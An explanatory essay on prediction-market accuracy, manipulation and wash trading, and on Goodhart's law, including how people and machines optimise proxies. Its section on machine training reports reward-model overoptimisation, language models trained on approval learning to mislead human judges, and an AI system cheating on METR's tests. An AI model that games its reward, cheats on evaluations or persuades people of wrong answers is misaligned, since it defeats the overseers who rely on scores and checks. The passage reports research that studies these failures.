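Prices are calibrated if b is 1 and too close to 50% if b is above 1, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a week before closing, b was 1.83. A 70-cent price implies odds of 2.33 to 1, and 2.33 to the power of 1.83 is about 4.7, so the actual odds were about 4.7 to 1, or an 83% chance. The next table shows the same calculation for other subjects and times before closing.

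| Kalshi contracts priced at 70 cents | Last hour | One to two days before closing | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 70% | 74% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 67% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 69% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 67% | 69% |

Political prices were too close to 50 cents at almost every time horizon, while weather prices were too far from 50 cents in the last hours. The same biases appeared in a check that didn't assume any formula, where political contracts priced at 75 cents came true about 89% of the time and weather contracts at that price about 69%. The political bias also appeared on Polymarket, where b averaged 1.45.

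Politics had by far the worst calibration of the six subjects but the best Brier score, 0.12 against 0.16 to 0.19 for the others. Political prices usually leaned towards the right answer but not far enough. A reader who knows this can correct for it, which would be impossible if prices were the same whether or not the event was going to happen.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for the bias by calculating what each purchase in 588 million Polymarket trades would have returned if the buyer had kept the contract to the end. Contracts bought for less than 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, though the margin of error includes no loss. Contracts bought for 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents per dollar.

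The return on longshots depends on the weighting. Longshots lost 6.3% when every contract had equal weight, regardless of how much people had spent on it. They gained 4.1% when the researchers first grouped related contracts into events, such as all the candidates in one election, and gave every event equal weight.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose 19 events each have one longshot at 5 cents, and one of the 19 comes true. Its buyer makes a profit of 19 times the stake and the other 18 buyers lose everything, so the average gain is about 5%. A twentieth event has 19 longshots at 5 cents, and all of them fail. The average loss is then 47% across the 38 contracts, but zero if returns are averaged within each event first and then across the 20 events. On Polymarket, the losses were similarly concentrated in events with many contracts and in those that attracted the most longshot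 money, so a 5-cent contract is not necessarily overpriced.

Both studies find the bias in Polymarket's political contracts. In cryptocurrency contracts, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe find it too, but Le finds almost none. This may be partly because Le left out prices below 5 and above 95 cents, where much of the other study's evidence lies. In sports, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe find that longshots made money. In Le's data, Kalshi's sports prices were nearly right within two days of closing, but more than a month ahead they were as compressed as political prices.

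The accuracy of prices also seems to depend on the time left within a single game. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 23 million trades on basketball, baseball and hockey games on Kalshi. Between four hours and half an hour before the end, prices matched the results closely. In the last ten minutes, hockey teams priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never won. Le's figures pool the whole last hour, which would hide most of this late error.

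Moshrefi suggests that people with losing bets pay too much for the other side to limit their losses. But that would make the likely winner too expensive, and in these data it was too cheap. How the trades were sorted may explain the pattern better. Nobody betting on a close hockey game knows that it will end within ten minutes. If the trailing team equalises, the game goes to overtime, and bets from shortly before the goal may no longer fall in the last ten minutes. Those that do come mostly from games in which the comeback failed, so cheap teams would seldom win even if every price had been right at the time. This could also explain why the distortion was largest in hockey and smallest in basketball, where one shot can turn a deficit into a lead.

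Kalshi also offers parlays, contracts that pay only if several results all happen. If contracts on three teams in separate games cost 60 cents each, the parlay should cost about 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 cents. Moshrefi found that parlays cost more than the individual prices imply, and that the markup grew with the number of games, even when the individual prices were well calibrated. A parlay's price therefore overstates its chance of paying out, for a reason unrelated to how well traders judge the games.

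### How much of the error comes from waiting

Le's b, averaged over all subjects and trade sizes, rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. Page and Clemen had found the same pattern in older data from Intrade, an Irish exchange that closed in 2013, where prices were reasonably accurate for near events and more biased for distant ones. Their theory of locked-up money predicts this, but traders may also be worse at judging the distant future.

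To separate the two explanations, Gebele and Matthes studied Polymarket contracts where little doubt remained about the outcome. The contracts had to run for at least two weeks and have one side at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. For each length of time until settlement, they took the highest prices, which they reasoned reflected the least doubt, and treated the remaining gap to a dollar as the settlement discount. A price of 98 cents with 180 days to go, for example, implies a return of 4.2% a year. They then divided other prices by the discount factor for the same wait and checked whether the results matched outcomes better.

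Before this correction, near-certain contracts were priced below their eventual payoff on average, and the gap grew by about 3 cents with every extra 180 days. The correction removed between 48% and 88% of that growth, depending on which prices were used to set the discount.

| Price used to set the discount | Average yearly return it implies | Shortfall added by 180 more days |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 3.0 cents |
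| The highest | 3.1% | 1.6 cents |
| 0.1% from the top | 4.4% | 1.2 cents |
| 0.5% from the top | 6.9% | 0.4 cents |

The method's main weakness is that traders may still doubt the outcome. If they thought the 98-cent contract had a 1% chance of failing, the return they wanted for waiting would be about 2.1% a year, half the original estimate. Distant events leave more room for doubt, and the method would count that doubt as part of the return for waiting. The 88% figure is the most vulnerable because it relies on prices further below a dollar.

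Gebele and Matthes checked some of the contracts by hand. One was on whether the Earth is flat, which leaves little doubt, but another was on whether the United States would default on its debt by 2027, which is unlikely but possible. They also estimated the discount from some events and applied it to others, where it still removed 56% to 93% of the pattern. The curve therefore probably doesn't just fit the data it was estimated from, but this test can't rule out that doubt grows with distance in every group of events.

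They left out markets in which a near-certain price later reversed sharply, which could also create some of the pattern. Suppose 100 contracts each cost 95 cents and 5 of them fail, exactly as the price implies. If a researcher drops those five, the other 95 all pay a dollar and the price looks 5 cents too low. If distant contracts reverse more often, dropping the reversals would make the discount for a long wait look larger than it is.

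The correction does much less for ordinary prices. In a sample that also included prices of 90 cents or less, it removed 20% of the calibration error for contracts with more than 180 days to run, and about 1% for those with less than 30. Interest lost while waiting for a payout also can't explain why political prices on Kalshi were too close to 50% in the last hour. And it is too small to explain why Le's 70-cent sports contracts were 11 points too low more than a month ahead, since even a year's interest at 4% on 70 cents is under 3 cents.

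Findings also conflict on events in which Polymarket lets traders take out part of their money early. Gebele and Matthes found smaller discounts in these events, and they shrank further as the number of possible outcomes grew. If locked-up money were the main reason longshots cost too much, bets on longshots should lose less money in these events, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that they didn't. The settlement discount probably accounts for a few cents on a nearly certain contract with a year to run, and for only a small part of the favourite–longshot bias elsewhere.

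### Busy markets

Political contracts were the worst calibrated on Kalshi despite their large trading communities, with a median of 127 trades each against 47 for all contracts. Polymarket had nine times as many political trades as Kalshi, but its prices were only a little less compressed, with an average b of 1.45 against about 1.6 over the same waiting periods. The extra trading clearly wasn't enough to remove the bias, though subjects and exchanges differ in too many ways for these figures to show that it does harm.

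In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008), the finance economist Paul Tetlock (not the psychologist Philip Tetlock) studied TradeSports, an exchange for sporting and financial bets. He found that more liquid contracts, which are easier to trade in large amounts without moving the price, were no more accurate than others and sometimes less so. He attributes this to people who leave standing offers without realising that better-informed traders will accept them. Suppose news raises the true chance of an event from 50% to 60%. If 100 contracts are on offer at 50 cents, an informed trader buys them all and the price rises, but with 10,000 on offer the trader may run out of money first, and the price stays at 50 cents.

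Large bets weren't reliably better informed than small ones. In Kalshi's political markets, b was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. This is evidence against Wolfers and Zitzewitz's suggestion that prices improve when the rich have more influence, although the difference on Polymarket could be due to chance.

A few people may supply most of the information in a prediction market, in which case the number of traders matters less than whether any of those few are among them. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who identified a small group of persistently skilled traders on Polymarket whose trades tend to be followed by more accurate prices. They also cite Akey and colleagues, who found that profits were concentrated in a few accounts. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, a study of 6,300 accounts in an election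 market, found that most people who bet on a candidate kept betting in the same direction. It also found signs that a single large trader had manipulated the price.

Trading volume, the usual sign of a busy market, can be fake. In wash trading, one person trades between several accounts, or several people trade with each other, without really changing their positions. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues searched for it in Polymarket's complete trading history in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2026). They gave each account a starting score for how consistently it closed its bets instead of holding them to the end, then repeatedly averaged that score with those of the accounts it traded with.

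Averaging an account's score with those of its trading partners protects honest dealers. A dealer who buys and sells all day closes nearly every bet and starts with a score near 1. If her customers score 0.1 and her own score and theirs count equally, hers drops to 0.55 in the first round. An account that trades only with others like itself stays near 1.

By this method, nearly 25% of all Polymarket volume up to October 2025 looked like wash trading. The share was 45% in sports, 17% in elections and 3% in cryptocurrency. The overall share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. Polymarket charged no trading fees and didn't check identities, and traders hoped it would one day give free cryptocurrency to its most active users.

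Sirolly and colleagues stress that these are estimates, since nobody has a list of proven wash trades to check them against. Wash trades add no information, but they can attract attention to a market because Polymarket's home page ranks markets by the last day's volume. They may also affect other research. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe excluded buyers who dealt mostly with a few partners, which removed only 4% of the money spent, but this would have missed a ring that spread its trades over thousands of accounts.

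### Small groups of scientists

Markets on whether studies will replicate are tiny by comparison, but their traders know the subject. The Stockholm economists whom Hanson's paper inspired published their first results as *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber and colleagues, 2015). Researchers traded on 44 psychology studies that other laboratories were about to repeat, with fewer than 50 active traders in each of two rounds. Counting a price above 50 cents as a prediction of success and a price below it as a prediction of failure, the market was right about 71% of the 41 replications finished in time. A survey of the traders beforehand was right about 58%.

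Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four such projects covering 103 findings. The markets correctly predicted the replication result for 73% of them, though chance could easily have moved that figure by 4 or 5 points. Market prices were a much better sign of which findings would hold up than citation counts, since Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers that failed to replicate were cited more.

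Trading may not have been necessary. In the pooled data, prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, and average answers to a simple survey had a correlation of 0.56. The scientists evidently knew something about which findings were weak, and asking them worked almost as well as having them bet.

### Betting on the odds themselves

In February 2026, the price of a Polymarket contract nearly doubled for reasons unrelated to the event it covered. The new contract was on whether Jesus Christ would return by the end of 2026. "Yes" cost about 2.5 cents according to Edelstein (2026), in *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows*, or about 3 cents according to Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket*. Polymarket then added a side contract that would pay a dollar if the odds of Christ's return were above 5% for most of the hour after midnight on 17 February.

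The side contract cost about 25 cents at one point. A trader who spent $1,000 on it at that price would have had 4,000 contracts and made a $3,000 profit if the main price was high enough during that hour. He could lose almost $3,000 buying "Yes" on the Second Coming and still come out ahead, even if he was certain that it wouldn't happen. Traders who had bet against the side contract had an incentive to sell "Yes" whenever its price came near 5 cents. One user quoted by Gizmodo called the side contract a bet on whether manipulation would succeed.

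The main price peaked at 4.7 cents on 10 February. The side contract settled at zero after more than $665,000 of trading. Polymarket had meanwhile used the social network X to promote the rise in the odds, and a reader who saw only the number might have thought that somebody had new information. Rajiv Sethi, an economist who worked on the wash-trading study, wrote that the movements had "nothing to do with the aggregation of information".

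The price was still about 4 cents two days after the side contract closed. *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026) reports that a user had accidentally put $70,000 of trading rewards on the main contract, which by then may also have been keeping the price up. On 12 June, the main contract cost 2.1 cents, according to CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* (2026).

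Novelty contracts are easy to manipulate, but traders have also tried to manipulate the odds in a presidential election. In September 2024, Polymarket offered a side contract on which candidate would lead its main market for most of a three-hour period. Kamala Harris was at about 47 cents and Trump at 51. According to Sethi, a group of traders bet heavily on Harris to push her into the lead, and one of them staked about $2.5 million. Sethi worries that false odds can do damage in an election, because a candidate who seems to be winning finds it easier to raise money and recruit volunteers.

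A trader who manipulates a market price usually loses money, but can recover the loss through a side contract that pays out based on that price. Edelstein counted at least nine such contracts on Polymarket in February 2026, including one on the odds that Trump would acquire Greenland.

### What a published price leaves out

Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) argue in *Prediction Laundering* that published odds routinely hide how they came about. They observed Polymarket and its online communities over four months and interviewed 27 people as they explored the site. They use "prediction laundering" to describe how the market turns uncertain guesses, hedges and large strategic bets into a clean percentage that outsiders treat as objective.

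In their account, Polymarket first decides which questions people can bet on and how to word them. It then shows a single number that looks the same whether a buyer believes in the outcome, is insuring himself against it or is trying to move another contract. The price looks like the view of a crowd even when a few rich traders set it. Once a contract settles, arguments about whether it settled correctly disappear from view. Traders with technical skills can look up the underlying records, but most readers see only the percentage.

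Rohanifar and colleagues recruited people partly through professional and academic networks and didn't ask them to risk money, so the interviews can't show how often the public is misled. They also didn't set out to test whether the odds were accurate. Even when it's unclear where a price came from, it can be well calibrated, as sports prices mostly were in Le's data. Rohanifar and colleagues' criticism matters most when a reader has no record of similar prices, or when someone has a reason to move the price. In both cases, it would help to show readers how much of the price depends on a few accounts and whether a side contract refers to it.

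The case for using market odds anyway is that the alternatives have faults too. Moshrefi summarizes earlier research as showing that market forecasts have generally beaten polls and expert benchmarks, on subjects from elections to company sales. In *Prediction market accuracy in the long run* (2008), Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared prices on a small university-run exchange in Iowa with 964 polls from five presidential elections. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time.

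Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected that a poll measures opinion on the day it is taken and is not a forecast of the result. When they adjusted polls for the way early leads usually shrink, the polls did better than the market. This is a good defense of statisticians who can make the adjustment, but a weaker one of newspaper readers who take polls at face value, and it doesn't help pundits, who often avoid giving a number that anyone could check.

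Sethi writes in *Guessing Games* that prediction markets can be very good at combining information, even in situations without precedent, but that some of their promoters show an unwarranted "evangelical zeal". He thinks only data can settle whether markets beat good statistical models, and researchers have just begun to collect enough of it.

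## Selecting on a proxy and optimising it

A sign that tracks quality well across a whole population can track it much less well when people select on it or aim at it. Most of these records show how accurate a sign is on average, over every contract or every doctor. But people usually use a sign to pick whoever or whatever ranks highest. A hospital hires the applicant with the highest exam score, and a busy reader opens the most cited paper. Once a high score brings rewards, people also work to raise it.

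The economist Charles Goodhart gave this problem its name. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes how countries trying to control inflation in the early 1970s set targets for the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures governments had targeted. Goodhart made a throwaway remark at a conference in Sydney that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone tries to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put it more simply: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

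The social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that Campbell's may have come first. He held that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt both the number and the activity it is supposed to monitor. Both happened in a teaching experiment in Texarkana, an American town, where schools paid private contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores no longer showed what pupils knew, and pupils spent lessons memorising answers.

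### The best of a thousand

A proxy can disappoint even if nobody games it. Suppose 1,000 people take a test. Scores and ability both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.6. If we measure both in standard deviations from the average, the best estimate of someone's ability is

expected ability = 0.6 × score.

The highest of 1,000 scores is about 3.24 on average, so the top scorer has an expected ability of 0.6 × 3.24 = 1.94. The ability of the most able person in the group also averages about 3.24. An employer who hires the top scorer can therefore expect 60% of the improvement that a perfect test would give.

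To see where the rest went, treat each score as ability plus an independent error. The correlation is then

1 / √(1 + error variance / ability variance),

which equals 0.6 when errors vary 1.78 times as much as ability. Measured on the same scale as ability, the top score is 5.40 above average, of which 1.94 is ability and 3.46 is luck. A search for the highest score is partly a search for the luckiest candidate.

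| Candidates | Top score | Expected ability of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.92 |

The gap between the two columns widens as the search gets larger, but ability keeps rising too, so choosing the top scorer is still the right decision. However, the score becomes less able to separate people near the top. In this example, the correlation between score and ability is 0.6 among all candidates, 0.29 among the top tenth and 0.23 among the top hundredth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with bell-curve errors this correlation eventually falls to zero, but extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign, because the target keeps improving even as the proxy becomes less informative.

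Selecting people on a proxy can mislead researchers who then test the proxy only among those selected, because it will look weaker in that group than it is among all applicants. This may partly explain why college grades didn't predict how well New York's Teaching Fellows taught, if the programme used grades to help choose its Fellows from a much larger pool.

### When a few errors are enormous

When a sign's errors follow a bell curve, very large ones almost never happen. Other signs have *heavy-tailed* errors, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than a bell curve would allow. For example, a stolen exam paper can turn a failing student into the top scorer, and a song that gets a lucky start can collect far more downloads than its quality warrants.

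In an invented example, half the candidates have a quality of 2 and the other half 0. Each candidate's score is their quality plus an error, and an employer accepts everyone whose score reaches a certain bar. In one version, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the other, errors are always at least 1, and the chance that an error exceeds any larger number x is 1/x³. The errors have a similar standard deviation in both versions.

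| Bar | Accepted candidates who are good: bell-curve errors | Accepted candidates who are good: heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 96% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 66% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 52% |

When errors are heavy-tailed, an employer who sets a very high bar does barely better than one who hires at random. To reach a bar of 100, a good candidate needs an error of 98 and a poor one needs an error of 100. Both errors are very unlikely, but almost equally so, which makes passing weak evidence of quality. If errors follow a bell curve, slightly larger errors are far rarer. At a bar of 10, where the good candidate needs an error of 8 and the poor one needs an error of 10, the good candidate is about 80 million times as likely to pass, although hardly anyone of either kind would.

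Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the errors are independent of quality. If they have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of whatever passes falls back to the population average as the bar rises. If they have a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

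El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied proxies with heavy-tailed errors when quality lies between 0 and 1. As the cutoff on the proxy rises, expected quality first increases, then drops sharply to where it began. Under those assumptions, by their rough rule for safe selection, selecting less than the top half may already be counterproductive when the correlation between the proxy and the target is 0.9. Safely selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

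Few human signs are anywhere near that good, but the rule applies only if the errors have the heavier tail. If a handful of scientists are hundreds of times as productive as the rest, a huge citation count mostly reflects real productivity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that a proxy works extremely well at the top when quality has a much heavier tail than the errors. An observer who sees only the scores can't easily tell whether quality or error produced the extremes.

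Quality can even fall below average if the worst candidates get the largest errors. This might happen with a stolen exam paper, because the students with most reason to buy it are those who would otherwise fail. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse an example in which large errors go with low quality, and the expected quality of the candidates who pass falls towards the lowest possible value as the bar rises. In this example, quality falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because only a very poor candidate is then likely to have an enormous error.

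### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that people tend to lump together as Goodhart's law. These mechanisms often occur at the same time but require different responses.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the problem of the best of a thousand, in which selecting for a high score also selects for luck. The forecaster at the top of a leaderboard, for example, has probably been lucky as well as good. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to handle and recommends "just use Bayes". In the test example, that means multiplying each score by 0.6, which lowers expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. Bayesian correction can change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. A freelancer who averages 4.8 stars from 200 clients is often a better choice than one with 5 stars from two.

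*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. A price of 60 cents on a contract that settles next week mostly reflects probability. But someone who searched Polymarket for the highest-priced contracts on impossible events would find ones like the contract on the Second Coming, where the price mostly reflects other things, such as the cost of waiting for settlement. Bayes' rule alone won't fix this for an observer who has seen only ordinary prices, because those prices don't show where the relationship changes.

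*Causal* Goodhart happens when people try to bring about a result by improving a measure that is correlated with it but doesn't cause it. Suppose conscientious doctors prepare carefully for exams and also check on their patients more often. A hospital that hires high scorers will get conscientious doctors. But giving its current doctors a crash course in exam technique will raise their scores without helping their patients.

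In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people manipulate the proxy for their own ends. The Texarkana contractors did this, as did the traders who pushed up the odds of Christ's return in February 2026 to win a side bet. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention a story, which they say may be a legend, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras. The story illustrates how a reward can make the original problem worse, in this case by increasing the number of snakes.

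A sign may have worked last year only because nobody yet had a reason to manipulate it, so testing it on last year's results doesn't protect against the adversarial kind of failure.

### Competing on a proxy

People can end up pursuing a proxy instead of the goal it stands for without anyone deliberately cheating. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, argues that every competition has to rank people by something measurable, and that people then aim for whatever it measures. Universities, for example, want true and relevant research but rank scientists by publications and the standing of journals.

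Oliver Braganza's model in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) combines this pressure on individuals with a form of cultural evolution. Simulated competitors choose how much effort to make, partly because they want to win and partly because they care about the real goal. Those who score badly on the proxy may drop out, and newcomers who copy the winners' methods, with small variations, replace them. For instance, a laboratory that runs small, quick studies may publish more and so train more of the next generation, who then run similar studies because that is how they learned to do science. Braganza calls the result "lock-in". People can go on competing in a way that most of them know is harmful, because anyone who stops falls behind.

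In the 2019 version, the proxy and society's goal are two directions separated by an angle. The cosine of the angle measures how much each unit of a person's work contributes to the goal when she works only on the proxy. At 0 degrees the cosine is 1 and the proxy is perfect. At 60 degrees it is 0.5, so her work contributes half as much as it would if she aimed at the goal directly. At 90 degrees her work contributes nothing, and at larger angles it does harm.

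Braganza's model also includes two benefits of competition: it makes people work harder and reveals who is talented. The same geometry shows when harder work is worth the distortion. If competition turns all effort towards a proxy at 60 degrees, society still gains as long as people work more than twice as hard as they otherwise would. At 80 degrees, they would have to work almost six times as hard. Students who cram for a demanding anatomy exam may therefore become better doctors than students who face no exam and learn only what interests them. But Braganza notes that in experiments with contests, people tend to try hardest when competition is moderate.

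The model suggests that corruption settles at a level that depends on how informative the proxy is and how much people care about the goal. That is less bleak than "inevitable corruption". *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Braganza co-wrote, uses the phrase "inherent risk". This milder phrase fits the evidence better. Braganza concedes that much of the evidence for corruption is qualitative, drawn from interviews, editorials and surveys. Complaints about league tables show that people dislike them, but not whether schools would teach better without them.

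Competition can also keep a proxy accurate if rivals profit from exposing its errors. A trader who finds a contract at 70 cents that should cost 50 can make money by selling it, which pushes the price down. Nobody earns anything by discovering that a stranger is less able than her diploma suggests. An employer who finds out may quietly let her go, and the next employer sees the same diploma. Scientists are somewhere in between, because refuting a famous result can make a career but checking an obscure one rarely does. Even traders correct a price only when the profit is worth the effort, which is why some of the random price changes on Manifold were still visible after 60 days.

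### Machines trained on a score

Researchers who study Goodhart's law often apply it to artificial intelligence, because training a machine consists largely of raising a score. A common way to train chatbots begins by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A separate program, the *reward model*, learns to predict these preferences. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The score is a proxy for people's approval, which is a proxy for a correct or useful answer.

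Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as training pushes the score higher. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its outputs. They then optimised a language model against the small models and checked the results with the large one. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

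One method they tested was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, as the employer did with 1,000 candidates. The gain in the large model's score followed the curve

gain = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β are constants and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and has vanished at twice that distance. Distance grows very slowly with n, however. If 1,000 answers were enough to reach the peak, wiping out the gain would take about 50 billion, assuming that the curve held that far. Training by trial and error changes the language model itself and can go much further. Larger reward models and more data from the judge made the decline start later.

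Gao and colleagues thought that the language models of 2022 weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy strategically, and warned that their curves might not hold once models were. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) still found a similar rise and decline in newer training methods that don't use a separate reward model. Coste and colleagues (2023) almost eliminated the decline by scoring each answer with several reward models and keeping the answer whose lowest score was highest.

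Heavy-tailed errors could make the problem much worse, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot, and most of the results looked close to a bell curve. A program that searched for strings with extreme scores also found no scores high enough to cause the catastrophe in their theory. But in that theory, light-tailed errors are harmless only if they are unrelated to quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed suggests that the errors in their experiments were heavy-tailed or related to quality.

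Training on people's own verdicts doesn't solve the problem if people can't tell which answers are right. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training that rewarded approval made the language models more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. People with much more time would presumably have accepted fewer, but the short limit is fairly realistic because most people who ask a chatbot a question don't spend long checking the answer.

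Published scores serve as credentials for AI systems and have the same weakness. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied a leaderboard for programs that answer questions and pick out the sentences that support each answer. The leaderboard ranked the programs by how closely their answers and sentences matched a reference solution. People's ratings of the explanations from ten of these programs correlated poorly with the automatic scores. The scores also became less informative the more often developers used them.

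By 2026, the way testers scored cheating could greatly change an AI system's test result. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a system's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. A system that cheats may pass the automatic check without doing the work, so the estimate is higher if those runs count as successes than if they count as failures. Someone who saw only one of the two figures would not know how much it depended on that choice.

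### How far the comparison goes

People can respond to a measure before anyone uses it. If a university announces that it will count publications next year, its researchers may start splitting their work into more papers now. A training process only strengthens whatever has already scored well, whether or not anything in the system represents the test as a test. In Frankel and Kartik's model, students game an exam because they expect a reward. The model doesn't cover a process that finds high scores by trial and error.

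A school can make cheating harder by keeping the questions secret until the day of the exam. Hiding a reward model's workings from a training process does little good, because the process gets a score for every attempt and can exploit a flaw that no human has noticed. Braganza's laboratories are more like the training process than Frankel and Kartik's students are, since bad methods can spread among laboratories without anyone choosing those methods for their effect on the score.

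The contrast between AI systems and students may also be fading, since a capable system can recognise a test and look for a way round it, much as a student might. METR's cheating problem is the kind of case that Gao and colleagues expected their curves to miss. It doesn't show what the system intended, but the tester faces the same practical difficulty whatever the intent.

Unlike a training process, people also have reasons not to manipulate a score. Manipulation takes effort, it may be embarrassing, and many people want to do their job properly. Developers have to add disincentives to training deliberately, commonly by subtracting a penalty from the score that grows as the trained system's behaviour moves away from the original system's. This penalty works roughly like the rising disincentive to gaming in Frankel and Kartik's theory.

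Developers have the advantage of controlling their proxy. When they find that a reward model overrates long answers, they can retrain it and start again, whereas an employer can't revise the diplomas of past graduates.

### Keeping a proxy useful

A proxy can stay reliable even when people try hard to raise it, if the easiest way to raise it also improves the target. For most people, the easiest way to pass a driving test is to learn to drive, so driving schools that teach to the test do little harm. A proxy's reliability also depends on the size of its largest errors and on the chance that somebody will occasionally check the target itself and gain by reporting what she finds. When these conditions don't hold, the observer can still change how he uses the proxy.

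An observer can give a proxy less weight than the data seem to justify, as Frankel and Kartik recommend in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022). In the earlier example, students gained 2 for each point of estimated quality. An observer who makes the best use of their scores treats an extra point as half a point of quality, and his average squared error is 0.50. If he commits in advance to counting it as only 0.42 of a point, students game less, the scores become more informative and his error falls to 0.46.

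The official's promise to discount scores is hard to keep. Once the scores are in, they are so much less distorted by gaming that the best estimate would count each point as 0.59. If students expect him to use that weight, they will game more and the benefit will disappear. A published admissions formula that he can't change therefore works better than a private intention to be sceptical, because it stops him from breaking the promise.

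Limiting the reward for extreme scores helps against heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe in their theory. In the example with two kinds of candidate, an employer who treats every score above 5 as a 5, and picks at random among the people who reach it, gets a good candidate 82% of the time, compared with 52% if he insists on a score of 100. A pass-or-fail certificate works like this, because nobody gains more from an extremely high mark than from a pass.

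If the errors follow a bell curve, an employer who takes the same precaution gives up almost half the benefit of the test to guard against errors that don't occur. Among the 1,000 people who took the test, the top scorer has an expected ability of 1.94, compared with 1.05 for someone picked at random from the top tenth.

Combining several proxies avoids that sacrifice, and Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest researching it. If the 1,000 candidates took four tests, each as accurate as the first and with independent errors, the average score would have a correlation of 0.83 with ability. The top scorer's expected ability would rise from 1.94 to 2.70. But if one coach can prepare a student for all four tests, their errors aren't independent, and the gain will be smaller. Similarly, referees who have all heard of Vernon Smith don't make independent errors, so combining their judgements will help less.

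Another approach is to limit how far behaviour may move from what people have already tried and found acceptable. In machine training, this change is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the trained system gives every answer as often as the original did and grows as the two diverge. Kwa and colleagues show that this limit can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original system gives an answer worth a million points once in 10¹⁸ attempts, purely because of an error in the reward model. Training that makes this answer appear once in 100,000 attempts raises the average score by 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003, and nearly every answer is as good or bad as before. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would take a divergence of at least 50, which an ordinary penalty on divergence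 would discourage.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) identified a different weakness. Developers usually compare the trained system's individual actions with those of the original, but small changes in each action can add up. A driver who steers one degree further left at every moment barely changes any single movement but ends up off the road. Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing how often each system ends up in each situation. They also prefer to measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence, which increases much more when something almost unheard of becomes merely rare. In the million-point example, the divergence would be about 100 million.

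Any such limit also excludes real improvements that look different from past practice. A geology department that hired only people whose work resembled its earlier successes would be hard to fool, but it would have rejected Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift.
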